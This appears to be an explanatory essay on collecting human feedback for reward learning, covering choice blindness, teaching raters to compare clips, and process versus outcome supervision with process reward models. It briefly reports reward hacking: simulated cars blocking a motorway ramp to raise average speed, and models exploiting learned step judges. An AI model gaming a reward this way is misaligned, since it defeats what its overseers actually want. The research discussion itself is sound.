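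In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

These were quick choices with little at stake, and a dispatcher who plans routes every day may have better insight. Still, it is safer to treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the dispatcher says that narrow roads matter only because of crashes, we can offer a wide road and a narrow one that are equally quick, with barriers and a speed limit that make them equally safe. If the dispatcher keeps choosing the wide one, the stated reason was incomplete.

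People may also answer differently because they know a program is learning from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a program the norms they thought it should have.

### Teaching people how to compare

A researcher can tell people how to judge clips instead of finding out how they already do it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery-van game that Knox and colleagues used. They encouraged some people to judge by partial return, the rewards inside the clip, and others by regret, and compared both groups with people who got no such encouragement.

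They tried four versions. In the first, people saw the relevant score beside each clip. In the second, they learned to work out the score themselves, practised with feedback, and then had to say which clip scored higher. In the third, they moved to an unfamiliar space game after the lessons. The fourth changed only the wording of the question. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the intended rule, first without the encouragement and then with it.

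| What changed | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Wording of the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

For the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people ten points towards partial return. Asking which reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already judged that way.

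The groups were small, with nine or ten people in each except in the first version. In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 participants, mainly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The effect could differ in a less carefully selected group.

Training can also make people apply a rule they don't believe in. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. A researcher who trains people knows better which question they are answering, but they might have chosen a different one.

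For complete plans, judging outcomes differs from judging decisions only when chance is involved, and the results are weakest in that case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added teleporters that sent the van to a random place and tried two new wordings. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 66% to 61%. Asking which path people would prefer *to start with*, to make them consider where the van ended up, raised agreement with the intended rule from 68% to 69%. Neither change was statistically significant.

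They also suggest collecting both kinds of answer. For example, we could show the dispatcher a trip through the tunnel and an equally quick trip on a dangerous road, both ending safely, and ask which trip turned out better and which driver chose better. If the dispatcher picks the tunnel only for the second question, the dispatcher objects to the risk. If the dispatcher picks it for both, something about the drive itself probably matters too. No participant in the study answered both kinds of question, so we don't know whether people can judge the two separately.

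### A whole trip or a piece of one

The researcher also has to decide how much of each trajectory to show. People have to guess the result from a short clip, but with complete trajectories a single answer has to cover every step.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows how heavy that burden can be. One of its simulated tasks is to give insulin to a patient over 5,760 steps. Calculating regret for clips would take too much computation in these tasks. Some of the noise in the results may come from the difficulty of assigning credit within complete trajectories.

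The paper's solution starts from a hand-written reward function and learns only a correction to it. In a traffic task where people want short journeys, the hand-written function instead rewards a high average speed. The automated cars learn to block the ramp onto the motorway, which keeps the traffic already on it moving fast. When the hand-written function ranks two trajectories the way a person does, training discourages changes to their rewards. When it ranks them the opposite way, training favors lowering the rewards in the rejected trajectory over raising those in the preferred one.

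This concentrates the correction on the blocked ramp. But raising the rewards for letting cars join would fit the comparisons equally well, so choosing between the two corrections requires an assumption. The program's assumption is sensible when hand-written rewards err by being too generous, and the program relies on it less as it collects more answers.

### Marking every step

Researchers can also show people the whole trajectory and have them mark each step. Those who train language models call this *process supervision*, and call feedback on the final answer alone *outcome supervision*.

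The early comparisons used school mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on final answers and feedback on each step led to similar numbers of right answers, but that getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps or a program trained to imitate it. The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check every step of a model's solutions and trained a program to predict their verdicts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over feedback on final answers at about 8%.

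Judging each step could separate means from ends directly. A dispatcher who marks a van's turn into a school playground as wrong is objecting to how the van was driven, whatever time it arrived. The judge needs a standard for steps that doesn't depend on the result. Mathematics has one, because a step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't.

But having people mark each step is expensive, so researchers have automated the marking in a way that makes it depend on the final answer again. To mark a step, a language model finishes the solution from that point several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight attempts and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

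If the model can recover from a wrong step one time in five, at least one of the eight attempts succeeds 83% of the time, and the wrong step is labeled correct. If the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only one time in twenty even after a correct step, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the correct step is labeled wrong. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a judge trained on such labels learns how likely the model is to finish successfully rather than whether the step is right.

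Zhang and colleagues compared judges trained on three kinds of label. They gave each judge a score out of 100 for finding the first error in a solution and recognising solutions without errors. They also had each judge pick the best of eight solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions used for training | Finding errors | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
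| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Attempts to finish the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The judge trained on attempts was the worst at finding errors but slightly better than the others at picking right answers, so the last column alone doesn't show that it was bad at judging steps. Zhang and colleagues found that existing step judges often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that they had shifted towards judging results.

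Both kinds of judge are called *process reward models*. Because other researchers use the name for models that predict success, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains in a footnote that it means the kind that checks steps.

### When a step is good because of where it leads

Suppose the van reaches a junction where it can stay on the main road or cut through the playground. It has a 60% chance of arriving on time by the main road and a 90% chance through the playground. The usual driver cuts through one time in three, so the chance of arriving on time is 70% before the driver picks a route. We watch two trips, one by each route, and both happen to arrive on time. The table shows the total marks for the two steps of each trip under three systems.

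| What each mark measures | Main road | Playground |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving on time after the step | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 |
| Change in that chance | −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Whether the rules allow the step | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The first system rewards the driver for cutting through the playground, because it treats a promising position as valuable in itself. The second doesn't reward the shortcut, but it can't penalize it either. Its marks always add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the junction, so any two trips that arrive on time get the same total. This is potential shaping again, with the chance of success as the potential. Only the third system contains any information about how the driver behaved.

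Some methods mix the first two. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a 2024 method in which each step's reward is the chance of success plus a multiple of the change in that chance.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result that fits the table. Rewarding each step by its *advantage*, which here is the average change in the chance of success, does not change which behaviour is best. Using the chance of success itself as the reward can lead to worse behaviour. Advantage rewards therefore suit anyone who cares only about results, but they add no preference about means.

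Another of their theorems, like Ren and Xie's for fixed recordings, shows that the total reward for each whole trajectory can be enough to learn from if the recordings cover the individual steps well. Their method is to look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals.

However, Jia and colleagues assume that the totals already include everything that matters. If the totals record only whether the van arrived on time, splitting them into steps won't reveal that the dispatcher objects to the playground.

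Research in 2026 still compares feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that checks on final answers are reliable but don't show which steps helped. It adds that learned judges of individual steps give more detail but can be biased, and that models can learn to exploit them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding steps can produce needlessly long reasoning.

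*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that separate step labels may sometimes be unnecessary. A language model checks a solution by reasoning about it, marking each step and giving a verdict on the final answer. Training rewards only the verdict, yet the model also gets better at marking steps. That makes sense in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. But learning to predict punctual arrivals would not teach a program to mark the playground as a bad step, and might teach it to mark the playground as a good one.

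Even when people mark each step accurately, their marks don't show how much of one thing they would give up for another, which comparisons of complete plans can show. The dispatcher who marks the turn into the playground as wrong hasn't told us whether saving three minutes would excuse it, or thirty, or whether no amount of time would. To find out, we have to offer a choice between trips that cross the playground and slower trips that avoid it.
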